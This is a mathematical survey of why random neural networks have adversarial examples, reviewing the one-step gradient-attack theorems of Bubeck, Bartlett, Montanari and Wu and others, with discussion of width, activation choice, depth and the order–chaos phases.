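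A short move can't switch off most of the active neurons. With d = 100,000 and m = 1,000, the singular values of W lie between about 0.9 and 1.1. At x, about 31% of the neurons have wᵢ·x above 0.5. A move of length 3 changes the vector of values wᵢ·x by at most 3.3 in Euclidean length, and switching off one of these neurons requires a change of at least 0.5 in its value, so at most 43 of them can switch off. At every point in the ball of radius 3, about 265 or more neurons are therefore active, and the gradient norm is at least 0.9 × √0.265, or 0.46. Gradient flow of length 3 shifts the output by at least 1.39, which exceeds the output's size in about 95% of draws. The input has norm 316, so the move is less than 1% of its length.

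In deeper networks, from the second weight matrix on, each inactive neuron removes a column from the matrix that enters the gradient, so the matrix must stay surjective after losing most of its columns, whichever they are. Daniely and Schacham prove that a Gaussian matrix with k rows and d columns has this property if k is a small enough fraction of d. Multiplying any fixed unit vector by the matrix gives d independent Gaussians. Except with probability exponentially small in d, even the smallest of these in absolute value, say the lowest fifth, have a sum of squares bounded away from zero. Covering all unit vectors takes a number of test vectors exponential in k, so the total chance of failure stays small only when k is well below d.

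This step of the proof requires the layers to shrink. In the two-layer bound, the same limit appears as the factor 1 − √(m/d), which reaches zero when the hidden layer is as wide as the input. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the theorem remains true without shrinking layers. Their bound also covers only the gradient's length, not its direction. If the gradient turned sharply along the way, a long straight step could miss the boundary, so they follow the gradient continuously or in very small steps.

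### From three facts to a flip

Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture for two-layer networks over a large range of widths above d, and showed that a single step is enough. Their argument needs three facts about a fixed input x of norm √d, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output f(x) is at most of order 1.
2. The norm of the gradient ∇f(x) is at least of order 1.
3. Within any distance R of x that is small compared with √d, the gradient changes by only a small fraction of its length.

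The first fact follows from Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on large deviations of sums of independent terms. For a wide ReLU network, the inequality bounds |f(x)| by about 3.3 in 99% of draws (the Gaussian limit gives 1.8). The proof of the second fact splits the weight vectors as Montanari and Wu do, and gives a ReLU gradient length of about 0.7.

The third fact is local linearity, and most of the work goes into proving it. Once it is available, the flip takes a few lines. Suppose an attacker wants to change the output by η. If f were exactly linear, the step

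δ = η · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

would do it, and its length is |η| / ‖∇f(x)‖. For any other f, let ρ be the largest relative change of the gradient within that distance, which means the largest value of ‖∇f(x + δ′) − ∇f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖ over all δ′ no longer than the step. Bubeck and colleagues' lemma then bounds the error of the linear prediction:

|f(x + δ) − (f(x) + η)| ≤ ρ|η|.

As the input moves from x to x + δ in a straight line at constant speed over one unit of time, the output changes at a rate equal to the inner product of δ with the gradient at the current point. If the gradient stayed equal to ∇f(x), this rate would be exactly η. The gradient along the path differs from ∇f(x) by at most ρ‖∇f(x)‖. Multiplying this bound by the length of δ shows that the rate differs from η by at most ρ|η|. Integrating this error over the unit of time gives the lemma.

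If we choose η with the opposite sign to f(x) and at least ten times its size, and if ρ is at most 1/10, then f(x) + η has the sign of η and a size of at least 0.9|η|. The error is at most 0.1|η|, so the output after the step has the opposite sign to f(x) and a size of at least 0.8|η|, which is at least eight times the original. The step still has a length of order 1.

An attacker who only wants to cross the boundary can take a shorter step. By the same lemma, any |η| above |f(x)|/(1 − ρ) flips the sign. No point in the ball has a gradient longer than (1 + ρ)‖∇f(x)‖, so a change in the ball must have length at least |f(x)| / ((1 + ρ)‖∇f(x)‖) to flip the sign. When ρ is small, the adversarial distance is therefore almost exactly |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖, and the gradient direction is almost optimal.

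For a ReLU network without biases, this estimate also has a geometric meaning. The output scales in proportion to the input, so f(x) = ∇f(x)·x wherever the gradient exists. Dividing |f(x)| by ‖∇f(x)‖‖x‖ therefore gives the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient and the input. The relative distance is small because these two vectors are nearly perpendicular, as independent directions in high dimension almost always are. Bartlett and colleagues start from the same observation about random linear functions and extend it to functions that are almost linear near x.

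### Why the gradient of a smooth network hardly changes

For a smooth activation, the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, determines how fast the gradient changes. For the two-layer network it is

∇²f(x) = (1/√m) · Σᵢ aᵢ σ″(wᵢ·x) wᵢwᵢᵀ.

The curvature of f in the direction of a unit vector u is u·∇²f(x)u, which equals (1/√m) · Σᵢ aᵢ σ″(wᵢ·x)(wᵢ·u)². Each wᵢ·u is a Gaussian of variance 1/d, so (wᵢ·u)² is about 1/d. The signs aᵢ are random, so the m terms largely cancel and their sum is of order √m/d. Multiplying by 1/√m gives a curvature of order 1/d in any direction fixed in advance.

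The worst direction has more curvature than a typical one because there are so many directions. Covering the unit sphere in d dimensions takes a number of test directions exponential in d. For the bound to hold in all of them, the chance of failure in each must be exponentially small in d. A Gaussian exceeds √d standard deviations with about that probability, so the bound on the Hessian is, up to logarithms, √d times the typical curvature of 1/d, or 1/√d. Over a distance R, the gradient can then change by at most about R/√d, which is small compared with its length whenever R is small compared with √d.

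Bubeck and colleagues expect the bound to hold at all inputs whose norm is at most polynomial in d, so that f is close to linear over regions far larger than the step the attacker needs. They warn that f may be very complicated at distances comparable to √d, which they call macroscopic. At smaller distances, which they call mesoscopic, the boundary near x is close to a hyperplane. Ford and colleagues could only observe such flatness in image classifiers, but it has been proved for random networks.

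The formal proof bounds the change in the gradient directly, without using the Hessian. The bound must hold for every displacement δ in the ball and every direction v in which the gradient might change. Bubeck and colleagues first prove it on a finite grid of pairs (δ, v), then use the smoothness of σ to show that the change in the gradient along v varies little between neighbouring grid points. They need a grid spacing of about 1/m, so the grid has roughly m^(2d) points. This count introduces the logarithm of the width into the result, and with it an upper limit on the width. Up to logarithms, the final bound on the change is R(1/√d + 1/√m). The second term matters for networks narrower than the input, which the theorem also covers.

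The resulting theorem requires σ to be non-constant and Lipschitz, with a Lipschitz derivative, as the hyperbolic tangent is. The width m must exceed a constant that depends on the permitted failure probability γ, and log m must be small compared with d. One gradient step then flips the sign with probability at least 1 − γ, and its length is at most a constant times √(log(1/γ)). Lowering the failure probability from 10% to 0.1% makes this bound only 1.7 times as large.

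### ReLU networks and the microscopic scale

The ReLU has a kink at zero and no second derivative there, so we can't use a Hessian to track how the network's gradient changes. The ReLU's slope is 0 or 1, and the gradient changes only when a neuron switches between the two. Each switch adds or removes a vector aᵢwᵢ/√m of length about 1/√m.

A rough count shows why the switches change the gradient only slightly. For a displacement of length R, perpendicular to x and fixed in advance, a neuron switches if its boundary, the hyperplane wᵢ·y = 0, passes between x and the displaced point. The probability of this is the angle between the two points, as seen from the origin, divided by π, which is about R/(π√d) when R is much smaller than √d. With R = 1, the probability is 1.1% at d = 784 and 0.08% at d = 150,528, so in a network with a million neurons, about 11,000 switch in the first case and 800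 in the second. Their contributions to the gradient have random signs and mostly cancel, so the gradient changes by about 15% of its length in the first case and 4% in the second.

A wide random ReLU network has hundreds or thousands of kinks between an input and its adversarial example, yet the gradient at the input still predicts the flip. These networks, at least, can therefore be nearly linear along a path that crosses many linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* took such crossings as a refutation of the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

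Turning the count into a proof for all displacements at once is harder than it is for smooth networks. The bound on a grid doesn't extend to the points in between, because two points on opposite sides of a neuron's boundary have different gradients however close they are. Bubeck and colleagues therefore separately treat a third, microscopic scale, where displacements are much shorter than 1 and the gradient changes in jumps.

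Bubeck and colleagues ask how many neurons can switch within a tiny distance ε of a grid point. A single neuron's boundary comes that close with probability about 2ε. If ε is about m⁻⁴, a typical grid point has hardly any boundaries this close, but there are exponentially many grid points, and some have more. A union bound over the grid shows that, with high probability, no grid point has more than 4d such neurons. A count of order d is hard to avoid, because as many as d − 1 boundaries can meet at one point away from the origin, where a tiny move can switch all of those neurons. They then show that the combined length of any 4d of the vectors aᵢwᵢ/√m is at most of order √(d/m), up to logarithms. The jumps are therefore harmless if m is large enough compared with d.

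Bartlett and colleagues' general requirement is that the gradient changes by at most ε + φ(r) at distance r from x, and that this total is small compared with the gradient. The term ε allows for jumps and doesn't depend on r, while φ(r) grows with r. In their networks, ε shrinks as the layers get wider.

The ReLU theorem requires the width m to be at least a constant times d log²d and below about exp(d^0.24). Bubeck and colleagues note that a slightly different proof allows any exponent below 1/2. Daniely and Schacham's proof requires m to be much smaller than d, so neither result covered widths close to d. Bartlett and colleagues closed this gap in the same year, and Montanari and Wu later removed the upper limit.

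These conditions are asymptotic in d and give no useful guarantee for networks of ordinary size. The proof bounds the change in the ReLU gradient by 20 times the fourth root of R/√d, plus the term for jumps and some logarithmic factors. For R = 1, even the first term alone falls below a tenth of the gradient's length only when d exceeds 10¹⁹. The rough count of switching neurons suggests that far smaller networks already behave as the proof predicts, and experiments confirm this.

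### One direction for every input

The gradient step depends on the input, because which neurons are active depends on it. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues remark that they could prove the same theorem with a direction that doesn't depend on the input at all,

s = (1/√m) · Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ.

This vector has length close to 1. Moving the input along s tends to raise wᵢ·x for neurons with output weight +1 and lower it for those with output weight −1. Both changes raise the output if the neuron is active, by 1/m on average per unit of distance. About half of the m neurons are active, so the output rises at a rate of about 1/2. The rate along the gradient itself is about 0.71, so s makes an angle of about 45° with the gradient at any input fixed in advance. An attacker who uses s therefore needs a step only √2 times as long as one along the gradient. The median length of the step along s is 0.95,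 or 0.25% of the input's norm at d = 150,528.

Because s is the same everywhere, a step along it can change the sign of a random ReLU network's output on most inputs. The attacker must subtract a multiple of s from inputs with a positive output and add it to the others. Subtracting 3s from every input makes nearly all the outputs negative, which changes the sign only for inputs whose output was positive. This attack also requires σ to have a non-zero average slope. For σ(t) = |t|, the slopes on the two sides of zero cancel, and a step along s has almost no effect.

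Trained networks have a similar weakness. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single small perturbations that make leading image classifiers mislabel most natural images. Bubeck and colleagues cite this work as the practical counterpart of s. The match is only partial, because the trained networks' perturbations also carry over from one network to another, whereas the vectors s of two independently drawn random networks are nearly perpendicular. If the random model correctly explains why one perturbation works on most images, the transfer between networks must come from something that trained networks share, such as their data.

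The vector s also helps to show how steep the network is at its steepest point. The theorems above concern an input fixed before the weights are drawn. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, consider all inputs at once, including any that an attacker picks after seeing the weights. They prove that the Lipschitz constant of a random two-layer ReLU network, the largest ratio of output change to input change, is of order 1 in the scaling that Bubeck and colleagues use. It is therefore only a constant factor larger than the gradient norm at a typical input, and the adversarial distance is at least of order 1 at any input whose output is of order 1. For deep random ReLU networks, *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) likewise shows that the maximum over all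 inputs matches the value at a single point up to logarithms.

For the lower bound, Geuchen and colleagues use a fact about every two-layer ReLU network, random or trained. Far out along s, the only neurons whose output still changes are those with wᵢ·s > 0, and far out in the opposite direction they are those with wᵢ·s < 0. The slopes at the two ends add up to the length of s, so at least one of them is half that length or more. However, these slopes may have little to do with how the network behaves near its data.

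### The experiments

Bubeck and colleagues tested how large d and m need to be in practice. For each setting, they drew 100 random ReLU networks and 100 random inputs of norm √d per network. For each input x, they searched for the smallest η, up to 20 in absolute value, for which adding η∇f(x) to x flips the sign of f(x).

With one hidden layer, the attack flipped every sample once d and m were above 50. The smallest successful η and the gradient norm stayed nearly constant as d and m varied, in networks with up to a million neurons. Very narrow networks can behave differently because their output weights may all have the same sign. If they are all +1, a ReLU network never has a negative output, so no change to the input can flip its sign. With five neurons, all the output weights have the same sign with probability 1/16, but with 50 this essentially never happens.

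The constant step size is better evidence for the theorem than the perfect success rate. With a gradient norm of 0.7, η = 20 gives a step of length 14, while an input with d = 50 has a norm of 7. At that dimension, the search allowed changes twice as long as the input, which is too large to count as adversarial. But the step needed to flip the output does not grow with d, so its length relative to the input shrinks as the theorem predicts.

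Bubeck and colleagues repeated the test on networks with two to six hidden layers of equal width, a case their theorems do not cover. As before, the step size and gradient norm stayed roughly constant and the attack reached 100% success, although the d and m needed for this appeared to grow with the number of layers.

Adversarial training against one-step attacks can produce a network that withstands them but still fails under attacks with several steps. The one-step lemma implies that such a network isn't close to linear around its inputs. If its gradient were almost constant out to the nearest adversarial example, a single gradient step of about that distance would also flip the output.

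## Does extra width or another activation make a random network robust?

The one-step theorem of Bubeck and colleagues covers only widths that are subexponential in the input dimension d. For the ReLU, the maximum width is about exp(d^0.24). Ignoring constants, this is about 140 at d = 784, which is below the theorem's own minimum width. Bubeck and colleagues left open the case of widths exponential in d, which they thought might be different in nature because such networks should resemble the infinitely wide limit. Bartlett and colleagues also wrote that the behavior of very wide networks was unclear.

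Montanari and Wu found these limits puzzling because, taken literally, the limits allow exponentially wide networks to be more robust than narrower ones, even though both generalise about equally well. Lee, Bahri and colleagues had found in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) that the accuracy of trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 approached that of the infinitely wide model as the networks became wider. It would be odd if robustness alone increased suddenly at some enormous width.

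The limit could also be a weakness of the proof, whose grid of test points grows with m. The rough count of switching neurons gives a relative change in the gradient that doesn't depend on the width.

### What a network becomes at infinite width

Take two fixed inputs x and y. Each hidden neuron adds one term to f(x) and one to f(y), and these pairs of terms are independent from neuron to neuron. By the central limit theorem, f(x) and f(y) become jointly Gaussian as m goes to infinity. The same holds for any finite set of inputs, so the network becomes a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero, and its covariance is

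K(x, y) = E[σ(Zₓ) σ(Z_y)],

where Zₓ and Z_y are Gaussians with variances ‖x‖²/d and ‖y‖²/d and covariance x·y/d. This function K, the kernel, depends on the activation and on the variance of the weights, but not on any individual weight.

For the ReLU and two inputs of norm √d at an angle θ, the result is the arccosine kernel,

K = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π.

At θ = 0 the kernel is 1/2, the variance of the output. The outputs have a correlation of 0.32 at perpendicular inputs and 0 at opposite inputs. Differentiating the kernel also gives the distribution of the input gradient. The gradient has variance 1/(2d) in each direction perpendicular to x, so its length is close to 0.71, the same as in a finite network.

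Neal proved the limit for one hidden layer in the 1990s. Lee and colleagues derived the kernel of a deep network layer by layer, taking the variances and covariance of Zₓ and Z_y in the formula for K from the previous layer's kernel. They let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, whereas Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, let them grow together. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) extends the limit to non-Gaussian weights, assuming only conditions on their moments. Adversarial perturbations of infinitely wide networks can therefore be studied through K, which De Palma and colleagues use to prove guarantees on the adversarial distance.

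If the activation σ is a Hermite polynomial of degree p, the infinite-width limit on the sphere is the spherical p-spin model from the physics of disordered magnets. Bubeck and colleagues note that earlier work on that model had already described the nearly linear landscape they found in finite networks.

Such results are harder to apply to finite networks. At n fixed inputs, the outputs approach those of the Gaussian process at a rate of 1/√m. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) shows that for polynomial activations the total error is at most of order √(n/m). But an attacker chooses the adversarial example after seeing the weights, so it is not a fixed input. A flip in the Gaussian process implies a flip in the network only if the two functions are close at every input the attacker might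 choose.

Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm (2021), in *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes*, proved explicit bounds of this kind. If σ is a polynomial of degree p, a width well above d^(5p − 1/2) brings the network close to a Gaussian process on the whole sphere at once. They also note that with σ(t) = t², a network much narrower than d³ is far from any Gaussian process. At d = 784, d³ is about 480 million. For the ReLU, their bound guarantees a root-mean-square difference of ε only at widths of about d^((log log d)/ε), which is about 10⁵⁵ neurons for ε = 0.1 and d = 784, ignoring constants. Even then, the difference can be large in the small region around an adversarial example, because the bound controls only an average over the sphere. Wiederhold and colleagues obtain the rate 1/√m for the largest difference over any bounded, closed set of inputs, but again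 for polynomial activations.

### Montanari and Wu's theorem

Montanari and Wu avoid this detour by analysing the attack directly at finite width. Their network has Gaussian output weights aᵢ of variance 1/m in place of ±1/√m, which makes little difference. The input x is fixed and has norm √d. The activation must be continuous and non-constant, with a derivative that exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. The attack moves x to

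xˢ = x − τs∇f(x),

where τ is the sign of f(x) and s sets the size of the step.

The theorem applies as d and m both go to infinity, at any rates, so m may grow like log d or like exp(exp(d)). For a suitable sequence of step sizes, the attack flips the sign with probability tending to one, while the length of the step relative to x tends to zero. The step size s must grow, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly. A step of fixed size always fails in some share of draws because the output is approximately Gaussian and has no upper limit.

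Exponentially wide networks are therefore no safer, and Montanari and Wu note that their results apply to the limiting Gaussian processes as well.

The conditions on the activation exclude functions with jumps, such as the step function that equals −1 below zero and +1 above it. With that activation, the network's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack can't start. But the network is still not robust. Daniely proved, without using gradients, that adversarial examples exist at a relative distance of order 1/√d for every odd activation, including this one.

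### Gaussian conditioning

The main difficulty in the proof is that the attack depends on the same weights that determine its effect. Let W be the m × d matrix whose rows are the weight vectors wᵢ, and a the vector of output weights. Let g = Wx be the inputs to the hidden neurons, and D the diagonal matrix with entries σ′(gᵢ). Then

∇f(x) = WᵀDa.

D depends on W only through g. Montanari and Wu therefore treat g as known and split W into its part along x, which g determines, and a remainder that stays independent. With P as the projection onto the directions perpendicular to x,

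W = gxᵀ/d + WP.

Substituting this into the gradient gives

∇f(x) = αx + κPz,

α = (1/d) Σᵢ aᵢgᵢσ′(gᵢ), κ² = (1/d) Σᵢ aᵢ²σ′(gᵢ)²,

where z is a standard Gaussian vector independent of g and a. For the ReLU, the sum in α is f(x) itself, so at d = 784 the piece along x has a typical length of only 0.025.

To find the output at xˢ, one needs the new inputs to the neurons, gˢ = g − τsW∇f(x). Here the same difficulty returns, because W now multiplies a gradient that itself depends on W. Montanari and Wu therefore condition again. They separate the part of W that the gradient has already revealed and replace the rest with an independent copy. For each neuron this gives

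gᵢˢ ≈ (1 − μ)gᵢ − τsaᵢσ′(gᵢ) − γuᵢ,

where the uᵢ are independent standard Gaussians, μ is of order 1/d and γ is of order 1/√d for fixed s.

Suppose a ReLU network has d = 784 and a million neurons, and the step has length 2. The random term γuᵢ moves a typical neuron's input by about 0.07, while the middle term moves an active neuron's input by only about 0.003. But the uᵢ are independent of the output weights, so their effects nearly cancel and change the output by only about 0.05. The middle term's effects all push the output towards zero and past it, and together they change it by 1.41, twice its typical size. In a wider network, the middle term moves each active neuron's input less, but there are more active neurons, and the total effect stays the same.

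### One direction instead of a ball

These figures come from the linear approximation, so the proof must also show that the network stays close to it. Bubeck et al. and Bartlett et al. showed that the gradient hardly changes anywhere in a ball around x. They had to control exponentially many displacements at once, and their limits on width come from this step. Montanari and Wu prove only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, which is enough because the attacker moves only in that direction.

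After the conditioning, the error of the linear approximation depends on three small coefficients: μ, γ and the coefficient of the middle term. Because these depend on the weights, the ordinary central limit theorem does not apply, and the proof needs a version that holds simultaneously for all small values of the coefficients. However large d and m are, these values form a three-dimensional cube, which is far easier to control than a d-dimensional ball.

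This approach also handles the ReLU's kink without treating microscopic distances separately. The average change in the output is −τs times the average product of a neuron's slopes before and after the step. The two slopes can differ substantially only if the neuron's input starts near a kink, which is rare for a Gaussian variable.

Linearity throughout the ball implies that the gradient direction is almost optimal, whereas linearity in one direction gives only an upper limit on the adversarial distance. Montanari and Wu's theorem therefore doesn't by itself exclude a much shorter perturbation in some other direction. For two-layer ReLU networks with output of order 1, Geuchen and colleagues' bound on the Lipschitz constant does exclude it.

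### The activation and the scale of the input

Montanari and Wu's proof also gives the limiting success rate for a fixed step size. From it one can work out how much the activation matters. Let r be the typical gradient length divided by the typical output size:

r² = E[σ′(Z)²] / E[σ(Z)²], with Z a standard Gaussian.

A gradient step of length ℓ then flips the sign with probability 2Φ(rℓ) − 1, so the median step length needed to flip it is 0.67/r.

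| Activation σ(t) | Typical output | Gradient length | Median step |
|---|---|---|---|
| t (linear) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| max(0, t) (ReLU) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| tanh t | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| t² − 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| max(0, t − 1) | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of σ(Z) by the average of σ′(Z)², explains why no activation in the table does better than the linear one. If σ(Z) has mean zero, r is at least 1 and the median step is at most 0.67. Activations with a nonzero mean can exceed this. For example, σ(t) = t + 10 raises the median step to 6.8, but it does so by adding a large constant to the output, and in most draws the network then gives nearly every input the same answer. The step still does not grow with d, so its relative length shrinks as d increases.

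All these figures assume an input of norm √d, and the theorem extends to norms between any two fixed multiples of √d. The scale matters for Montanari and Wu's example max(0, t − 1), because all the neurons output zero when x is much shorter than √d. If x has norm 1, an attacker has to raise some neuron's input above 1 to change the network's output, which takes a change to x roughly as long as x itself.

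Extra width can remove this protection and make the network less robust. Suppose x has norm √d/5. About one neuron in 3.5 million then receives an input above 1, so a network with 100,000 neurons almost certainly has no active neurons and outputs zero. A network with a billion neurons has nearly 300 active ones, and its output is tiny but not zero. By the same formulas, its median step is 0.035, which is 0.6% of the input's norm at d = 784, compared with 2.4% for the ReLU.

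### How often the attack succeeds

The general theorem gives no rate at which the success probability approaches one, because its proof uses a version of the central limit theorem without an explicit rate. For Lipschitz activations, which include the ReLU and tanh, Montanari and Wu prove an explicit bound on the failure probability. A longer step reduces one part of this bound but not the other, which is of order d^(−1/4) + m^(−1/4). If the bound's unspecified constant were 1, it would still allow a ReLU network of any width to resist the attack in 38% of draws at d = 784 and in 10% at d = 150,528. The limiting success rates suggest that the true failure probability is much lower.

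For smooth activations and subexponential widths, Bubeck and colleagues' theorem allows failure probabilities as small as about exp(−c√d) for a constant c. Unlike Montanari and Wu's bound, it can therefore cover a very long list of fixed inputs at once.

Montanari and Wu extend their general theorem to networks with any fixed number of hidden layers, all of whose widths go to infinity at arbitrary rates. The proof repeats the conditioning at each layer, with the same three kinds of change to the neurons' inputs. For convolutional networks, the one-step theorem of Daniely and Mehalel still requires that the widths not increase too much from one layer to the next.

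## How does depth change the sensitivity of a random network?

Montanari and Wu's extension to deeper networks keeps the number of layers fixed while the widths grow. Some limit on depth is necessary because a wide random ReLU network with enough layers usually gives the same answer to every input, and so has no adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues proved that random ReLU networks are vulnerable at fixed depth and nearly constant at very large depth.

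### The theorem for fixed depth

Take a ReLU network with L hidden layers, no biases and Gaussian weights, and fix a non-zero input x and a failure probability γ. With probability at least 1 − γ, one step along the gradient or against it flips the sign of the output and leaves the output at least as large as before. The length of the step relative to x is at most

C^L · √(log(1/γ)/d),

where C is an unspecified constant. The dependence on d is the same as for a linear classifier, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers.

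The layer widths may increase or decrease in any order, whereas Daniely and Schacham required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. The remaining condition is that the narrowest layer, counting the input as a layer, must be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest, with an exponent proportional to L. This holds for large enough d if every width is at most a fixed power of every other.

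The theorem applies only to networks far larger than any real one. The exponent in the proof is 240L, and even with one hidden layer and the unspecified constant set to 1, the condition requires d to exceed 10⁷⁸⁰. For networks of ordinary size, the evidence is experimental, such as Bubeck and colleagues' tests with up to six hidden layers.

### Replacing the ReLU gates with coin flips

A ReLU passes its input on or blocks it, so each hidden layer acts as a row of gates. Let Dᵢ(x) be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron in layer i that is active at x and a 0 for every other neuron. The gradient, written as a row, is then

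∇f(x) = W_{L+1} D_L(x) W_L ⋯ D₁(x) W₁.

As with two layers, the gates depend on the same weights that they multiply. Bartlett and colleagues remove this dependence with a symmetry argument. Reversing the sign of all the weights into a neuron switches it between active and inactive but doesn't change the distribution of the weights. The weights out of the neuron are also symmetrically distributed, so they can cancel the change of sign. At a fixed input, the gradient therefore has exactly the same distribution as a product in which independent fair coin flips determine which gates are open.

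Replacing the gates with coin flips makes the gradient a product of independent Gaussian matrices with about half their rows removed. Its length is easy to bound, and its direction is uniformly random. Since f(x) = ∇f(x)·x for a ReLU network without biases, the estimated adversarial distance |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ has the same distribution at every depth as for the random linear classifier. Its median is 0.67 for an input of norm √d. The factor C^L in the theorem comes from bounding the output and the gradient separately, which loosens the bound at each layer. Depth can change the true adversarial distance only by making the gradient change direction before the step reaches the boundary.

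### How the gradient changes from layer to layer

To show that the gradient hardly turns, the proof compares x with a nearby point y and switches the gates from their state at x to their state at y one layer at a time. The difference ∇f(x) − ∇f(y) becomes a sum of L terms. The term for layer j is

[W_{L+1} D_L(x) W_L ⋯ D_{j+1}(x) W_{j+1}] · (Dⱼ(x) − Dⱼ(y)) Wⱼ · [D_{j−1}(y) W_{j−1} ⋯ D₁(y) W₁].

The right-hand bracket propagates a change in the input up to layer j − 1, the middle factor keeps only the neurons in layer j whose gates differ between x and y, and the left-hand bracket propagates their effect to the output. The term is small if few gates differ or if the effects of those that differ cancel.

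This has to hold for every y in a ball around x, so the proof again uses a grid of test points, whose number grows exponentially with the dimension of the set it covers. The narrowest layer before layer j limits this dimension. If it has 50 neurons, everything that layer j receives from the ball has passed through a 50-dimensional space, so the grid only has to cover that space. Each later layer has at least 50 neurons, so its chance of failing at any one grid point is small enough to offset the number of points, up to a logarithmic factor. These factors multiply over the layers, so the condition on the narrowest width contains a power that grows with L.

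The proof bounds the middle factor in one of two ways, depending on the width of layer j. If the layer is not much wider than the narrowest earlier one, the counting argument that Daniely and Schacham used shows that a small move can switch only a small share of its gates. If the layer is much wider, many gates may switch, but their contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, as in Bubeck and colleagues' proof for two layers. So a narrow middle layer that satisfies the width condition does not protect the network.

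### Very deep ReLU networks are nearly constant

The converse theorem concerns networks with at least d³ hidden layers, all of the same width. The width must be at least (Ld)²⁰ and at most exp(√L). For large enough d, with probability at least 0.9, every two inputs x and y on the unit sphere satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| / |f(x)| ≤ C√(log d / d).

When the right-hand side is below 1, the output has the same sign everywhere on the sphere. Without biases, the output scales with the length of the input, so the sign is the same for all non-zero inputs. The theorem excludes some draws because the output's nearly constant value is random and occasionally falls close to zero.

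To see why this happens, follow the angle between two inputs through the network. If the inputs to a wide random ReLU layer are at an angle θ, the angle θ′ between its outputs satisfies

cos θ′ = sin θ/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

This is the arccosine kernel from the infinite-width limit, rescaled to equal 1 at θ = 0. The right-hand side is always larger than cos θ unless θ is zero, so every layer brings the two inputs closer together in direction. Two perpendicular inputs move as follows:

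| Hidden layers | Cosine | Angle | Chance of different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 1 | 0.318 | 71° | 40% |
| 2 | 0.494 | 60° | 34% |
| 3 | 0.605 | 53° | 29% |
| 10 | 0.872 | 29° | 16% |
| 100 | 0.996 | 5° | 3% |

The last column uses the probability θ/π that two jointly Gaussian outputs with correlation cos θ differ in sign. For small angles the map is close to θ′ = θ − θ²/(3π), so the angle tends to zero slowly and is about 3π/L after a large number L of layers.

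The theorem needs far more layers than the table suggests because it covers all pairs of inputs in a network of finite width. Bartlett and colleagues track the distance between the images of every pair of points on a very fine grid and show that random errors at each layer don't undo the contraction. At d = 784, the theorem would require about 480 million layers, each with more than 10²³¹ neurons.

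An odd activation, meaning one with σ(−t) = −σ(t), rules out this kind of collapse in a network without biases because the outputs for x and −x are always opposite. Daniely's theorem on odd activations holds at any depth.

### Order and chaos

For other activations, and for networks with biases, depth can push nearby inputs apart. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues determined whether this happens using mean-field theory in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016). This method replaces the values in each wide layer with a Gaussian distribution and follows its variance and correlations from layer to layer. The weights have variance σ_w²/m and the biases have variance σ_b².

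The average squared input to a neuron usually settles at a fixed value q within a few layers. What then happens to two nearby inputs depends on

χ = σ_w² · E[σ′(√q Z)²], with Z a standard Gaussian.

Each layer multiplies the squared length of a small random change by about χ. If χ is below 1, nearby inputs converge, and the network is in the ordered phase. If χ is above 1, nearby inputs separate until their correlation reaches a fixed value below 1, and the network is chaotic. Large weights favour chaos, while large biases favour order because each neuron adds the same bias whatever the input. Poole and colleagues found close agreement with these predictions in simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer.

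Depth can greatly reduce adversarial distance. In tanh networks without biases, with weights scaled so that the input to each neuron has variance 1, χ is about 1.18, and each layer makes the gradient about 8.5% longer relative to the output. The linear estimate of the median adversarial distance falls from 0.62 with one hidden layer to about 0.13 with twenty. The same growth amplifies random noise, so chaotic networks become more sensitive to changes in every direction, not just adversarial ones.

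Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues sort infinitely wide networks in a similar way, into low-disorder, sparse and high-disorder classes, in *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024). ReLU networks are sparse, with χ exactly 1. In a follow-up, *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), they calculated the average size of the decision boundary on the sphere. With weights and biases scaled to keep the variance at 1, this average is χ^(L/2) times the size of a linear classifier's boundary. For the tanh networks above, twenty layers make the boundary about five times as large. An activation with a jump, such as the step function, gives an infinitely wide network a fractal boundary, which becomes rougher with every layer and comes close to filling the sphere.

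### Why a constant network is not a robust one

In the ordered phase, a deep network withstands adversarial changes because its output barely depends on its input. A classifier that labels every input "cat" is robust for the same reason. Robustness is useful only if the network still gives different outputs for inputs from different classes, and a deep ordered network gives nearly the same output for those too.

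Training does not easily fix this. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that differences between inputs die out in the ordered phase over a typical depth of −1/log χ layers. With χ = 0.9 this is 9.5 layers, so after 50 layers only about 0.5% of the original difference in correlation remains. The training gradient shrinks in the same way as it passes back from the output, so the early layers receive almost no signal. In the chaotic phase, the gradient grows exponentially. The paper tested networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that training worked only when the depth was not much larger than the scale over which correlations settle. That scale becomes infinite at χ = 1, so very deep networks can be trained if they start close enough to that value.

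Practitioners therefore have good reason to start near the border, where a random network still responds to its input. A ReLU network is at the border when its weights have variance 2/m, a common choice called He initialisation. But the angle map shows that differences between inputs still fade with depth there, though more slowly.

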